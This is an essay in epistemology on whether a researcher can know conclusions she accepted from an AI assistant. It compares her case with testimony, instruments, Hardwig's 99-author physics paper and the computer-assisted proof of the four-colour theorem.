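# Can a researcher know conclusions they reached by deferring to an AI assistant?

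## What it is to know something on someone else's word

People learn most of what they know from other people, books or measuring devices, and many now also learn from AI assistants, which are systems that answer questions or carry out research tasks in ordinary language. A person defers to a source when they believe a conclusion because the source gives it, without working through the grounds themselves. The standard examples in epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge, used to feature one person observing or reasoning alone, but philosophers have disagreed since long before computers about when deference gives a person knowledge.

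Suppose a hospital researcher planning a trial wants to know whether an antifungal drug raises the blood level of a heart medicine that many of her patients take. She asks an AI assistant, which combines patient records with a model of how the liver breaks down both drugs, and answers that the drugs do interact. The analysis runs to many pages of statistics that she doesn't have the training to follow. She believes the answer anyway, and it is correct. Does she know that the drugs interact?

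### Luck and the stopped clock

Her belief is true, but that isn't enough for knowledge, since someone who guesses a coin toss correctly also has a true belief. Philosophers used to treat knowledge as justified true belief, where justification is whatever makes a belief reasonable to hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) recounts how Edmund Gettier showed in 1963 that a person can have a justified true belief and still not know.

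Bertrand Russell had already described a case of this sort in 1948. A woman looks at a clock that reads noon, and it is noon. She does not realize that the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Her belief that it is noon is true, and she has a good reason for it, since clocks mostly work, but she does not know the time. If she had looked ten minutes later, she would have believed that it was noon and been wrong.

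Several philosophers have drawn a further requirement for knowledge from cases like this, called the safety condition. Under this condition, a person knows something only if she could not easily have believed it falsely. Pritchard, one of its main defenders, describes a safe belief as a true one that could not easily have been false when formed on the same basis. "Easily" refers to close situations, meaning those that differ only a little from the actual one. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, Timothy Williamson and Ernest Sosa allow no false belief in any close situation, whereas Pritchard allows a few, provided that none occurs in the very closest situations.

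Whether two drugs interact is a matter of stable chemistry, so they still interact in every situation close to the actual one, and the researcher's belief that they do could hardly have been false. If the condition applies only to that belief, the researcher meets it no matter how bad the assistant is. The problem is sharper in mathematics, because a true theorem could not have been false at all. Pritchard therefore also requires that the person could not easily have formed a different, false belief by the same method. The Internet Encyclopedia illustrates this with Pat, who pulls sentences out of a hat and believes each one. The first sentence is that oranges are fruits, and the second is that America is a province of Australia. Pat's belief about oranges is true and could not easily have been false, but her method produces false beliefs so readily that it does not give her knowledge of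 anything.

So we should ask what else the researcher might have come to believe. If the assistant would have denied the interaction had she typed the two drug names in the other order, she is in the same position as the woman with the clock. Her belief is safe if the assistant would have given the right answer under any ordinary rewording, and for similar pairs of drugs too.

Not everyone accepts that knowledge requires safety. *Knowing Full Well from Testimony?* presents two kinds of situation in which a hearer's belief is not safe and yet seems to be knowledge. In an example from the philosopher Juan Comesaña, Judy stands at a crossroads directing guests to a party down the left-hand road. The host wants to avoid a man named Michael, so if Michael turns up, Judy will give him the same directions and the host will then move the party elsewhere. A guest who very nearly came disguised as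 Michael asks Judy the way, and she directs him correctly. He could easily have been misled, but most people would still say that he knows where the party is. The example is a reason to doubt that safety is strictly required for knowledge. But it does little to show that someone can know things from a source that often makes mistakes, and safety remains a useful test for such sources.

### Reasons and reliability

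The two main kinds of theory about what would justify the researcher's belief disagree about whether she has to be aware of what justifies it.

Internalists hold that justification depends on things the believer can reach by reflection, such as her experiences, her memories, and the reasons she could state. Most evidentialists, who hold that a belief is justified when the believer's total evidence supports it, have been internalists. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) defends a demanding version of internalism, on which a belief can amount to knowledge only when the believer has reasons that could serve as premises for it. The paper's example is the existence of transfinite numbers, which measure the size of infinite collections. Someone can believe they exist because she takes the proof to be reliable, but according to the paper, only someone who has worked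 through the proof is fully justified.

By that standard the researcher falls short, since she could not give a single premise of the analysis. But hardly anyone could meet the standard for more than a small part of what they believe, as the paper concedes. People with limited time have to leave most of the reasoning to others, though they still have a duty to reason carefully in their own field and to keep evaluating the sources they use elsewhere. This concession matters for the drug case because it separates having reasons for the conclusion from having reasons to rely on the source. Suppose that over the past year the researcher compared forty of the assistant's answers about drug interactions with the hospital's own reference work and found two errors. She still cannot explain why this interaction occurs, but she can give an argument for believing that it does, and she has access to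 every premise. A moderate internalist could call her belief justified, but not if she had made no such comparison and had nothing else to go on.

Reliabilists drop the requirement of access. They hold that a belief is justified when it comes from a process that mostly yields true beliefs, whether or not the believer knows that it does. Alvin Goldman gave the theory its classic form in 1979. He observed that wishful thinking, hunches and hasty generalisation tend to produce error, while perception, memory and good reasoning mostly produce truth, and he proposed that this difference separates unjustified beliefs from justified ones. The process must clearly be right well over half the time, but Goldman set no exact figure because the everyday notion of justification has no exact boundary either. For the researcher, then, justification depends on the assistant's actual record with questions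 like hers, and if that record is good, her belief is justified even if she never checked it.

The usual objection is that this makes justification too easy to get. *Reliabilism and its Rivals* (Beddor 2026) retells Keith Lehrer's story about a man called Truetemp. A surgeon secretly implants a device in Truetemp's head that measures the air temperature and turns each reading into a thought. Truetemp wakes up, finds himself thinking that it is exactly 74.5 degrees outside, and believes it. The process is extremely reliable, yet it seems absurd for him to trust a number that has popped into his head.

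Goldman replied to a similar case that such a person has evidence against his belief. Truetemp knows that people cannot feel the temperature to half a degree. This knowledge is a defeater, which is information that removes the justification a belief would otherwise have. Beddor finds the reply attractive and tests it with the case of a baby who has reliable clairvoyance and no experience that would count against it. He is inclined to think that the baby's clairvoyant beliefs are justified, which suggests that Truetemp's beliefs are unjustified because he ignores evidence against them.

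The researcher is not quite in Truetemp's position. She knows that she is using an AI assistant and that other people use such systems for work like hers. She has probably also heard that these systems sometimes invent facts, so her background knowledge gives her reasons both to trust the answer and to doubt it. She could also acquire a specific defeater. If a colleague tells her that the assistant has been confusing two antifungals with similar names, she can no longer simply go on believing the answer, even if the colleague is mistaken. Goldman's theory accommodates this by requiring both a reliable process and the absence of defeaters. Philosophers still dispute whether reliabilists can explain what a defeater is without relying on their opponents' idea of evidence.

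Internalists' second argument is that reliability is not even necessary for justification. In their example, a demon makes all of a person's perceptions illusions, though everything seems to her just as it does to anyone else. Her perceptual beliefs are nearly all false, but most people judge that she is reasonable to hold them. In the hospital version, a saboteur has corrupted the reference work so that it agrees with a faulty assistant. A conscientious researcher checks her forty answers against it and finds that nearly all of them match. It would be harsh to call her belief unjustified, though she certainly lacks knowledge.

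A third difficulty, which philosophers call the generality problem, may be the most troublesome in practice for AI assistants. We can describe the process that produces a belief broadly or narrowly, and its reliability changes with the description. We could describe the researcher's process as asking an AI assistant, as asking this version of the assistant about two well-studied drugs, or as accepting a long statistical analysis that she could not read. The same system might get nearly everything right under one description and do poorly under another. There is no agreed rule for choosing among them, so the reliabilist verdict on the drug case depends partly on which description we choose.

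### Taking someone's word

Philosophers use the word "testimony" for any case, in or out of court, of one person telling another that something is so, and for the belief the hearer forms by accepting it. A column in Communications of the ACM points out that people say they know their own date of birth because their parents told them. Gelfert (2018), in *Testimony*, notes that most philosophers agree that people gain knowledge in this way. They disagree about how people do so and under what conditions.

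Reductionists hold that a hearer needs independent reasons to think the speaker reliable. Those reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony, or the hearer would be using one person's word to vouch for another's. On this view testimony is not a basic source of justification like eyesight, but reduces to other sources. The hearer perceives that someone said something, remembers how such statements have turned out before, and infers that this one is probably true. The position goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who thought there was "no species of reasoning more common" than reasoning from what other people report.

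This last requirement is hard to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes a problem for global reductionism, the view that a hearer needs reasons to think testimony in general is reliable. To check that Alice told the truth, I may have to ask Bill, and to check Bill I may have to ask Carly, and eventually I either return to Alice or never stop. Local reductionists require only that the hearer have reasons to trust this speaker, on this subject, on this occasion, and a long acquaintance may supply them. But a visitor to a foreign city who asks a stranger for directions to her hotel has no acquaintance with him, and she still seems entitled to follow the directions. Small children pose the same problem, because they have had no chance to check their parents' record.

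Rebus Community's *Social Epistemology*, an open textbook, gives a reductionist answer to the case of the stranger. Experience shows that people mostly follow conversational norms that require them to have evidence for what they assert. The stranger's assertion is therefore evidence that he has evidence for his claim, and this gives the claim some support even if the visitor never learns what his evidence was.

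Anti-reductionists think a hearer may believe what she is told by default, without first collecting reasons, unless she has a defeater. This view comes from Thomas Reid, a contemporary of Hume, who compared testimony to perception. Nobody has to prove that her eyes are reliable before she believes what she sees, and Reid thought people are similarly equipped by nature to tell the truth, to believe one another, and to sense when a speaker doesn't deserve trust.

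Critics say the view licenses gullibility. In an example of Jennifer Lackey's, a walker sees aliens drop a notebook written in what looks like English. It appears to report that tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The walker has no evidence against the report, but he would be foolish to believe it, because he has no idea whether the aliens use these words as he does or whether they usually tell the truth. Cases like this have led some philosophers to hybrid views. On one of them, the hearer needs only enough reason for her reliance on the speaker not to be irrational, but the speaker must also be reliable.

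Reductionism demands a lot of the researcher. She compared forty answers with the hospital's reference work, but that work is itself testimony, and so are any test results the assistant's developer has published. She has never measured a drug level in a patient's blood herself. A strict reductionist would require her to trace her reasons back to something she observed, such as whether patients fell ill after she relied on the reference work. An anti-reductionist would let her accept the assistant's answers by default, provided that an AI assistant's output counts as testimony, which is disputed. Even then, she could easily lose that default right, because many people have heard that these systems make things up. In practice she would need some positive reason to outweigh that warning, so both camps would ask much the same of her.

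### Reading an instrument

If the assistant is not a speaker, perhaps it is more like a thermometer. David Armstrong used this comparison in 1973 to explain knowledge in general, arguing that a belief that amounts to knowledge indicates the truth as a good thermometer indicates the temperature. The thermometer reads 98 when it is 98 degrees, and would show something else if it were not. Someone who believes the reading comes to know the temperature, although nobody has told her anything. The thermometer has no beliefs to be sincere about, and it cannot promise or lie.

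Truetemp's case shows that a nurse must know something about her thermometer. With an ordinary thermometer, her readings may be no more accurate than his, but she knows that it measures temperature, which scale it uses and roughly when it stops working properly. She does not seem to need to know how it works, since few nurses could explain the electronics in a digital thermometer. According to Boge, in *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Scientific Knowledge*, even manufacturers have only limited knowledge of how their instruments operate in detail, and they rely partly on rules of thumb and practical experience.

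Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, defend the same conclusion for the machine-learning methods astronomers use to make images of black holes. They point out that philosophers of experiment have long accepted that scientists can establish trust in a device such as a microscope without understanding how it works. Scientists do this by comparing what the device shows with what they can find out by other means, over a stated range of conditions. Computational reliabilism extends this reasoning to algorithms. Doboszewski and Elder argue, however, that astronomers should trust the images only where other methods provide an independent check on them.

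The researcher in the drug case can apply the nurse's standard, but she has to meet it separately for each kind of question she asks. A thermometer does one job, so a few comparisons with a second thermometer cover most of its future uses. An AI assistant answers questions on every subject, and forty good answers about common drugs may reveal little about how well it answers questions about a rare one. For some kinds of question, she may have nothing to compare the answer with.

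### Three depths of opacity

The assistant's analysis is hard to assess because it is what philosophers of science call epistemically opaque. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2008) defines a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time just in case she does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements at that time. These elements are roughly the steps that bear on whether the result is right. He also defines a stronger notion, essential opacity, which applies when her nature makes it impossible for her ever to know all of those elements. Humphreys had in mind computer simulations, which run through so many steps so quickly that no person or group of people could in practice reproduce them.

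Boge and Grünke, in *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*, add a third level, fundamental opacity, for processes that no agent of any kind could ever know completely. They put all three levels into logical notation, and a simplified version shows how they are related:

- Process *p* is opaque to agent *X* at time *t* if there is some relevant piece of information about *p* that *X* does not know at *t*.
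- It is essentially opaque to *X* if this holds at every time *t*.
- It is fundamentally opaque if this holds at every time *t* and for every agent *X*.

Boge and Grünke use Laplace's demon, an imaginary intelligence with no limits on memory or speed, to mark the boundary between the last two levels. The software that simulates particle collisions for the ATLAS experiment at CERN can involve about a million lines of code, and perhaps a hundred million once a computer has translated them into machine instructions. No physicist will ever review all of that, but the demon could, because every step follows a written rule. The same is true of a neural network, the kind of program that underlies today's AI assistants. They therefore count both as opaque to human beings but not opaque in principle. Their possible example of fundamental opacity comes from physics. On some versions of quantum theory,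 a particle has an exact velocity that no conceivable experiment could reveal.

The drug case involves two of these levels at once. The statistics in the assistant's report are opaque to the researcher today, but she could take a course or hire a statistician. No course will help her follow the billions of arithmetical operations inside the network that produced the report. People who say they "cannot follow" an AI system may mean either kind of opacity, and the remedies are quite different.

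Opacity does not settle whether the researcher knows. Humphreys counts a process as opaque to anyone who does not know *all* of its relevant elements, so the nurse's thermometer is opaque to the nurse. He calls it a long-standing question whether the user of an instrument must know what happens between input and output. If the user must know this, very little of what the staff of a modern hospital believe would count as knowledge. Opacity does prevent the researcher from catching mistakes by going through the steps and finding the bad one. She has to make up for this with outside checks, and the more opaque the process, the more she has to rely on them.

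### Knowing that and understanding why

Suppose the assistant is reliable on this kind of question, the researcher has good reason to think so, no defeater turns up, and her belief is safe. Then on most of the views above she knows that the drugs interact, but she still lacks something.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology* (2005) notes that the Greek word *episteme*, the root of "epistemology", can mean either knowledge or understanding. English distinguishes the two. To understand something is to grasp why it is so, well enough to explain it, question it and apply it to new cases. A pharmacologist understands this interaction. She knows that many antifungals block a liver enzyme that clears the heart medicine from the blood, so the medicine builds up. She can therefore predict that another drug that blocks the same enzyme will cause the same trouble, and that a heart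 medicine cleared by the kidneys probably will not. If a patient had no reaction, she would have some idea where to look for the reason.

The researcher can do none of this. She can warn her patients and repeat what the assistant told her, but when a doctor asks whether a different antifungal would be safer, she has to ask the assistant again. The assistant gave her the fact in a single sentence, but it could not have given her the pharmacologist's understanding that way, because understanding takes work by the hearer, however clear the explanation.

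How much this matters depends on what she has to do next. She may need only the bare fact to exclude some patients from a trial. To redesign the trial after an unexpected result, she would need to understand the mechanism or have a colleague who does. The cases that follow may also involve knowing that something is true without understanding why. For example, a mathematician can have excellent grounds for accepting a theorem but be unable to explain why it is true.

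## A physics paper that no single author could vouch for

In May 1983 the journal *Physical Review Letters* received an article with 99 authors from more than a dozen institutions in Britain, Israel, Japan and the United States. The article reported how readily a beam of high-energy light produces charmed particles, which are short-lived and contain a type of quark called charm. The philosopher John Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, used the article to ask who, if anyone, knew what it reported.

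Hardwig got the details from William Bugg, a physicist at the University of Tennessee and one of the 99. The experiment belonged to a series that cost perhaps $10 million. Making the equipment and improving the accelerator at Stanford took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. The team then split into five regional groups, which went through more than two million photographs, measured 300,000 interesting events and picked out 47 that involved charm. The West Coast group had 40 physicists and technicians, who spent about 60 person-years on roughly a third of the analysis. If the other groups worked at the same pace, the analysis took about 180 person-years and the whole experiment about 280, or seven forty-year careers.

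Nobody could have done the experiment alone, and trying would have been pointless because Bugg expected another group to find a considerably better technique within three years. All the authors were experimentalists, so none of them could have revised the theory if the results had required it. Most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither the theorists nor the experimentalists could have built the equipment. According to Hardwig, many of the authors would not know how the team had arrived at a given number in the article. The few people who had worked most closely on the data wrote a draft, and the team then met to argue about it.

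This case was extreme, but less so in particle physics than in other fields. The same journal published 42 articles on elementary particles in three months of 1983, and only five had a single author.

### From good reasons to knowledge

Hardwig's argument starts with an expert who has evidence for a claim and a layperson who has none, but who has good reasons to think that the expert has made the necessary inquiries. Hardwig holds that the layperson then has good reasons to believe the claim, even if she could not carry out the inquiry, assess its results or understand them. Otherwise a very large share of the beliefs in any complex society would be irrational. People would also become less rational as their society learned more, because each could master a smaller part of the evidence.

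Hardwig adds that the layperson's reasons are not evidence for the claim. He argues that the case for a claim gets no stronger when one more person hears that an expert accepts it, and that a chain of people citing each other has to end with someone who has looked into the matter. This is open to doubt, because a patient who hears a diagnosis from a competent cardiologist should become more confident that he has the condition, and evidence normally raises confidence. But most of Hardwig's argument still holds if the layperson's reasons merely depend on the expert's.

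He concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. A layperson can raise an objection, but only people with the expert's training can judge whether it is any good. She may therefore have to accept that her objection fails even though it still seems right to her. She can reasonably refuse to defer if she has grounds to think the expert is lying, biased or covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter less between specialists, who can test each other's arguments directly.

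All this concerns reasonable belief. To reach knowledge, Hardwig considers cases where one person knows that another person knows something. Scientists are in this position constantly, since they rarely repeat an experiment unless it is important and something about it looks wrong, and most of their footnotes appeal to someone else's authority. He describes a chain of five people. Applied to the charm experiment, with invented names and simplified physics, it looks like this:

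- Ana knows that the beam monitor worked properly.
- Ben knows how many of the candidate events are genuine.
- Carl knows that Ana knows this about the monitor, and he can work out from the monitor's readings how much light passed through the chamber.
- Dana knows that Ben knows the number of events and that Carl knows the amount of light, and she knows how to get the published rate from those two figures.
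- Edith, a theorist at another university, knows that Dana knows the rate.

Suppose there is no other way to learn the rate, and nobody who accepts it has checked both the monitor and the events. Does anyone know the rate?

### Who knows the rate

We could say that Dana and Edith each know the rate, although neither has the evidence for it. Hardwig calls this knowing "vicariously". It means giving up the old idea that knowing something requires having the evidence for it and understanding it. Alternatively, we could say that the five of them know the rate together but none of them knows it alone, so Dana may say "we know" but not "I know". This preserves the old idea, but makes the knower a group instead of a person. In 1985 Hardwig thought that philosophers might find this easier to accept. A third possibility is that nobody knows the rate, because research that depends on cooperation never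 produces knowledge. Hardwig left this to a footnote and thought an epistemologist would need courage to say it.

Miller and Freiman's *Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour* surveys what philosophers have said since. Several have defended some kind of group knower. Alexander Bird thinks the whole scientific community can be one, because scientists depend so heavily on each other's theories, equipment and software. K. Brad Wray allows this only for small research teams, because he thinks members of the wider community don't depend on each other enough. Karin Knorr-Cetina, who studied the physicists at CERN, treats the experiment itself, including its equipment, as the knower. Ronald Giere objects that an experiment has no consciousness or intentions, and that people can divide up the work of an inquiry without creating a new thing that knows the result. He seems right about bubble chambers,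 but his objection has less force against a team of physicists who argued over a draft and then put their names on it.

Other philosophers have defended individual knowledge. Hardwig himself did so in 1991, and Kappel's *Believing on Trust* (2014) proposes a way for trust to ground knowledge in Hardwig's cases. Jonathan Adler, Elizabeth Fricker and Alvin Goldman think Hardwig offers a false choice. In their view, people who believe an expert usually have plenty of indirect evidence, such as several reports that agree, signs that the expert is sincere and competent, or a record of correct predictions. If Edith has such evidence, she knows the rate for much the same reason that the hospital researcher might know about the drugs after checking forty of the assistant's answers against a reference work.

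Boaz Miller replies by comparing two scientists who have exactly the same evidence that their colleagues are trustworthy. The first scientist's colleague has done the work properly, but the second scientist's colleague has announced a discovery based on defective data. Only the first scientist gains knowledge. Since the two scientists have the same evidence, Miller concludes that the first scientist's belief is justified partly by evidence his colleague has. I think the comparison shows less about who the knower is than it seems to.

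Suppose one woman reads the time from a working clock and another reads it from a stopped one. They have the same reasons for their beliefs, but only the first knows the time. Nobody concludes that the working clock shares her knowledge. Facts outside a person's head can affect whether she knows something without anyone else sharing that knowledge.

Among recent writers, Machery (2025) comes closest to defending the view that nobody knows the paper's result. In *Science Without Trust*, he holds that knowledge and even approximate truth are rare in science outside its more mature branches. But his claim is about how often scientists are right, and it gives no reason to think that dividing up the work prevents them from knowing a result when they are right.

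### Character and betrayal

Dana's claim to know the rate depends on Ben having counted the events properly. In his 1991 paper, Hardwig asked what could make it reasonable for her to think he had. Rolin explains in *Trust in Science* that Hardwig's answer was Ben's character. Ben has to be honest, competent, conscientious and able to judge the limits of his own knowledge. Even competence depends partly on character, because becoming an expert and keeping up with a field take self-discipline.

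This is trust in a stronger sense than counting on something to work. The philosopher Annette Baier drew the distinction in 1986. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, she held that trusting people means relying on their goodwill, not merely on their fear or habits. Someone who expects a selfish colleague to act selfishly, and plans accordingly, relies on him but does not trust him. The difference is clearest when things go wrong. Dana would have been disappointed if a camera on the bubble chamber had failed, but betrayed if Ben had invented his measurements.

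Machery quotes Rosalind Coleman, a senior scientist who had a similar experience when a postdoctoral researcher in her laboratory made up the data behind an apparently groundbreaking finding. She had stopped reviewing his original data after his exciting first results, and she described the fabrication as a betrayal.

### How scientists police trust

Many philosophers, building on Hardwig and Baier, hold that scientists could not produce knowledge together without trusting each other in the strong sense, and that this trust is acceptable only because scientific communities keep it under control. Koskinen (2023) calls this the necessary trust view in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*.

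Trust is hardest to avoid where one scientist lacks the expertise to check another's work. Susann Wagenknecht calls such dependence opaque, and calls it translucent where the scientist could check the work but has left that to a colleague. Even a scientist with the right expertise has to trust her colleagues' judgement about which errors to risk. Wilholt (2013), in *Epistemic Trust in Science*, points out that choosing a method usually means trading off the reliability of positive results, the reliability of negative results and how often the investigation gives a definite answer. The charm team faced such a trade-off when it discarded ten of its 47 events for failing tests meant to exclude impostors. Stricter tests would have removed more impostors but also more genuine events.

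On the necessary trust view, it is acceptable for Dana to depend on work she hasn't checked in part because Ben is a responsible agent. He knows that she is counting on him, he can treat that as a reason to be careful, and his colleagues can hold him to account if he is not. Institutions give her further grounds for confidence. Ben's training makes it likely that he knows the accepted methods, and another expert can use his records to recheck his work if a problem comes to light. Referees and critics may notice mistakes, and another team may try to reproduce the result.

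These controls leave much unchecked. Rolin notes that peer reviewers assess whether an article is original, significant and well argued, but do not audit every stage of the research. Replication is expensive, and repeating the charm experiment in full might have taken another 280 person-years. Scientists also get more credit for new findings than for confirming old ones. The controls also depend on trust, since Dana has to assume that the referees were thorough and that Ben's records are truthful.

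In practice, scientists combine checking with trust. Wagenknecht studied research groups and found that their members questioned each other about their work and considered whether the answers fitted what they already knew. Dana would probably understand part of Ben's analysis and trust him for the rest.

### Whether incentives could replace character

Perhaps Ben's character doesn't matter, as long as he would lose more than he gained by cheating. Michel Blais argued along these lines in 1987, using a standard model from game theory, the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two researchers exchange results ten times. Each time, they get three points each if both report honestly and one point each if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets five points and the victim gets nothing. In any single exchange, each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. But suppose one of them plays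 "tit for tat", which means starting honestly and then copying whatever the other did last time. Over the ten exchanges, the other researcher earns 30 points by always being honest but only 14 by always cheating. Blais concluded that rewarding reliable colleagues and punishing unreliable ones could sustain cooperation without any appeal to virtue.

With the same numbers, though, a partner who is honest nine times and cheats in the last exchange earns 32 points, because no later round remains in which to punish him. Karen Frost-Arnold objects that many scientific exchanges happen only once, that some victims never discover they were cheated, and that junior researchers share their work even though they often have no power to retaliate. She also warns that heavier monitoring can backfire, because some scientists see it as disrespect and stop trying to live up to expectations. Hardwig's own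 reply was that sanctions for fraud are often missing or ineffective, and that "there are no 'people-proof' institutions".

In her earlier dissertation, *The Epistemological Importance of Trust in Science* (2008), Frost-Arnold argues that people also act from a sense of duty, which accounts based on self-interest leave out. But good character isn't enough either, because even researchers who care only about the truth can face social dilemmas, in which each person's best choice leaves the group worse off, as Zollman (2019) shows in *The theory of games as a tool for the social epistemologist*. Rolin's conclusion that character and incentives supplement each other therefore seems more plausible than an account based on either alone.

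Machery rejects the necessary trust view for a different reason. He thinks scientists can work together by relying on each other, by which he means assuming only that a colleague can give well-founded information and is trying to. A baseball manager relies on his best hitters in this way, though even Ty Cobb, one of the greatest ever, got a hit in fewer than four of every ten attempts. Machery recommends that scientists suspend judgement about what their colleagues tell them and check more of it.

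This might well make for better science, and it shows that cooperation can survive without trust, but it does not explain how Edith could know the rate. If she relies on Dana only in Machery's sense, she believes that the published figure might be right, which is too weak a belief to count as knowledge. To know the rate, she has to accept it on good enough grounds, whether they come from Dana's character, the team's record or the institutions around them.

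If people could know only what they had the evidence for themselves, neither Bugg nor any of his 98 co-authors would know the result of their own experiment. That is a strong reason to doubt such a strict definition of knowledge. So the fact that the hospital researcher cannot follow the assistant's analysis does not by itself show that she doesn't know the drugs interact. Anyone who argues that she doesn't know has to identify some other difference between her case and Edith's. Koskinen proposes one, which is that scientists cannot hold an AI system responsible for its work as they can a colleague.

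## The four-colour theorem and its computer proof

The people who did each part of the charm experiment could explain what they had done. This was not true of the proof of the four-colour theorem that Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, mathematicians at the University of Illinois, completed in 1976. A computer carried out much of the reasoning, and nobody has ever read that part through.

Appel and Haken had proved the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any map on a flat sheet of paper if countries that share a stretch of border must have different colours. Each country must be in one piece, and countries that touch only at a point may have the same colour. Francis Guthrie, a recent graduate of University College London, raised the question in 1852. Alfred Kempe, a barrister, published a proof in 1879, and eleven years passed before Percy Heawood pointed out a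 mistake in it. In *The Solution of the Four-Color-Map Problem* (Scientific American, 1977), Appel and Haken explained how they had repaired Kempe's argument.

### How the proof works

Kempe argued by contradiction, and so did Appel and Haken. Suppose that some maps need five colours, and take one with as few countries as possible. Four colours are then enough for any map with fewer countries. To show that this smallest map cannot exist, they needed a list of small arrangements of countries, which mathematicians call configurations, with two properties:

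- The list is *unavoidable*: every map contains at least one configuration from it.
- Every configuration on the list is *reducible*: it cannot occur in a smallest five-colour map.

A smallest map that needs five colours would have to contain one of the configurations, but it could not contain any of them, so no such map exists.

Kempe's list had four entries: a country with two, three, four or five neighbours. The list is unavoidable because, in a suitably tidied map of *F* countries, the average number of neighbours is 6 − 12/*F*, which is always less than six. Kempe also showed correctly that the first three entries are reducible. If a smallest five-colour map contained a country with three neighbours, merging it with one of them would give a map with fewer countries, which could be coloured with four colours. When the country is put back, its neighbours use at most three colours, which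 leaves one for it, so the original map needed only four. For a country with four neighbours, Kempe first had to free a colour by swapping two colours along a chain of countries. For five neighbours he made two such swaps, but he overlooked that the first can stop the second from working.

Appel and Haken replaced the faulty entry with well over a thousand larger configurations. They found an unavoidable list by discharging, a method Heinrich Heesch had introduced. It gives every country with *k* neighbours a charge of 6 − *k*. The average number of neighbours is 6 − 12/*F*, so the charges on any map add up to 6*F* − (6*F* − 12) = 12. The method then moves charge between neighbouring countries by a fixed rule. The total is still 12, so at least one country must still have a positive charge. A list of all the arrangements that leave a country positive is therefore unavoidable.

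Suppose every country in a map has at least five neighbours, and each country with exactly five gives 1/5 of a unit of charge to every neighbour that has seven or more. A five-neighbour country starts with a charge of 1, so it ends at zero unless it borders a country with five or six neighbours. A country with eight neighbours starts at −2 and receives at most 8/5, so it stays negative, as do countries with more neighbours. A country with seven neighbours starts at −1 and becomes positive only if at least six of those neighbours have five neighbours each, in which case two of the six border each other. So every such map contains either two adjacent five-neighbour countries or a five-neighbour country next to a six-neighbour one.

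Neither of these configurations is reducible. Appel and Haken had to amend their own, far more elaborate rule some 500 times before every configuration on the list was reducible. Testing a configuration meant going through the possible colourings of the ring of countries around it and showing that each could be extended inwards, if necessary after some swaps. A ring of 14 countries has about 20 million cases, according to Gonthier's *Formal Proof*. The work took 1,200 hours on three computers.

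### What people could check

Readers could follow the plan of the proof and all of the discharging argument. Appel and Haken had done the final version of that argument by hand, analysing about 10,000 neighbourhoods of positively charged countries, and they thought another person could check it in a couple of months. Nobody could check the reductions by hand, so the referees for the *Illinois Journal of Mathematics* went through the discharging in Appel and Haken's notes and tested the reductions with an independent program.

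Published counts of the configurations in the proof differ. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) traces the often-quoted figure of 1,936 to the announcement made when the proof was submitted, and adds that Appel and Haken removed about 100 redundant configurations before publication. Their October 1977 article gives 1,482.

Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, report that Appel recalled an early audience splitting by age. People over forty could not believe a proof by computer, while people under forty could not believe one with 700 pages of hand calculations. The younger group had reason to doubt the hand calculations. Appel's 13-year-old daughter did much of the work on the neighbourhoods, and Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, remarks that nobody seemed bothered about errors there. In the early 1980s Ulrich Schmidt, an engineering student,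 found an error in the discharging argument. Appel and Haken corrected it and maintained that it had never threatened the result.

### Tymoczko's argument

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that anyone who accepted this proof would have to change what they meant by "proof". His argument, in Secco and Pereira's reconstruction, goes roughly as follows:

1. A traditional proof is convincing, surveyable and formalizable. That is, it persuades mathematicians, they can look it over and verify it, and they could write it out in a formal language.
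2. The proof of the four-colour theorem is convincing and formalizable but not surveyable, since no one could verify the computer's calculations in a lifetime.
3. Mathematicians fill the gap with confidence in the computer, and that confidence rests on empirical facts about machines and programs.
4. They have therefore let experiments into mathematics.

Philosophers call knowledge *a priori* if its justification does not depend on experience, and *a posteriori*, or empirical, if it does. Tymoczko concluded that the four-colour theorem was the first mathematical proposition that people knew a posteriori. He thought philosophers would have to stop saying that mathematics has no empirical content, or that its theorems are more certain than anything in natural science. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, stress that he still thought mathematicians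 knew the theorem, but empirically.

Peter Swinnerton-Dyer had already made the comparison with experiments after using a computer to settle a problem in number theory in 1970. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* quotes his view that it seemed right to describe the work "in the way one would describe an experiment". He wanted someone else to attack the problem independently, with a different program on a different machine. Appel and Haken's referees did something close to this for the four-colour theorem.

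Whether the 1976 proof is surveyable depends on what "surveyable" means. Enayat (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, traces the idea to Ludwig Wittgenstein, for whom a proof had to be something people could recognise and reproduce, though it need not be short or easy. Secco and Pereira complain that Tymoczko sometimes means taking a proof in at a glance and sometimes means checking every step. They suggest borrowing a distinction between global surveyability, the ability to grasp that the steps suffice for the theorem, and local surveyability, the ability to verify each step. On this distinction, the 1976 proof is globally but not locally surveyable. Any mathematician can see why an unavoidable list of reducible configurations would prove the theorem. The hospital researcher is worse off, because even if every calculation in the assistant's pages of statistics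 were right, she could not say why they would establish that the drugs interact.

### Simon says

Tymoczko also told a story about Martians, which *The Informal Logic of Mathematical Proof* recounts. Simon, a Martian mathematician, is a genius without equal. He proves many important results but states others without proof. His prestige is so great that the Martians come to accept "Simon says" as a form of proof. Tymoczko saw no formal difference between citing Simon and citing a computer, since both are appeals to authority.

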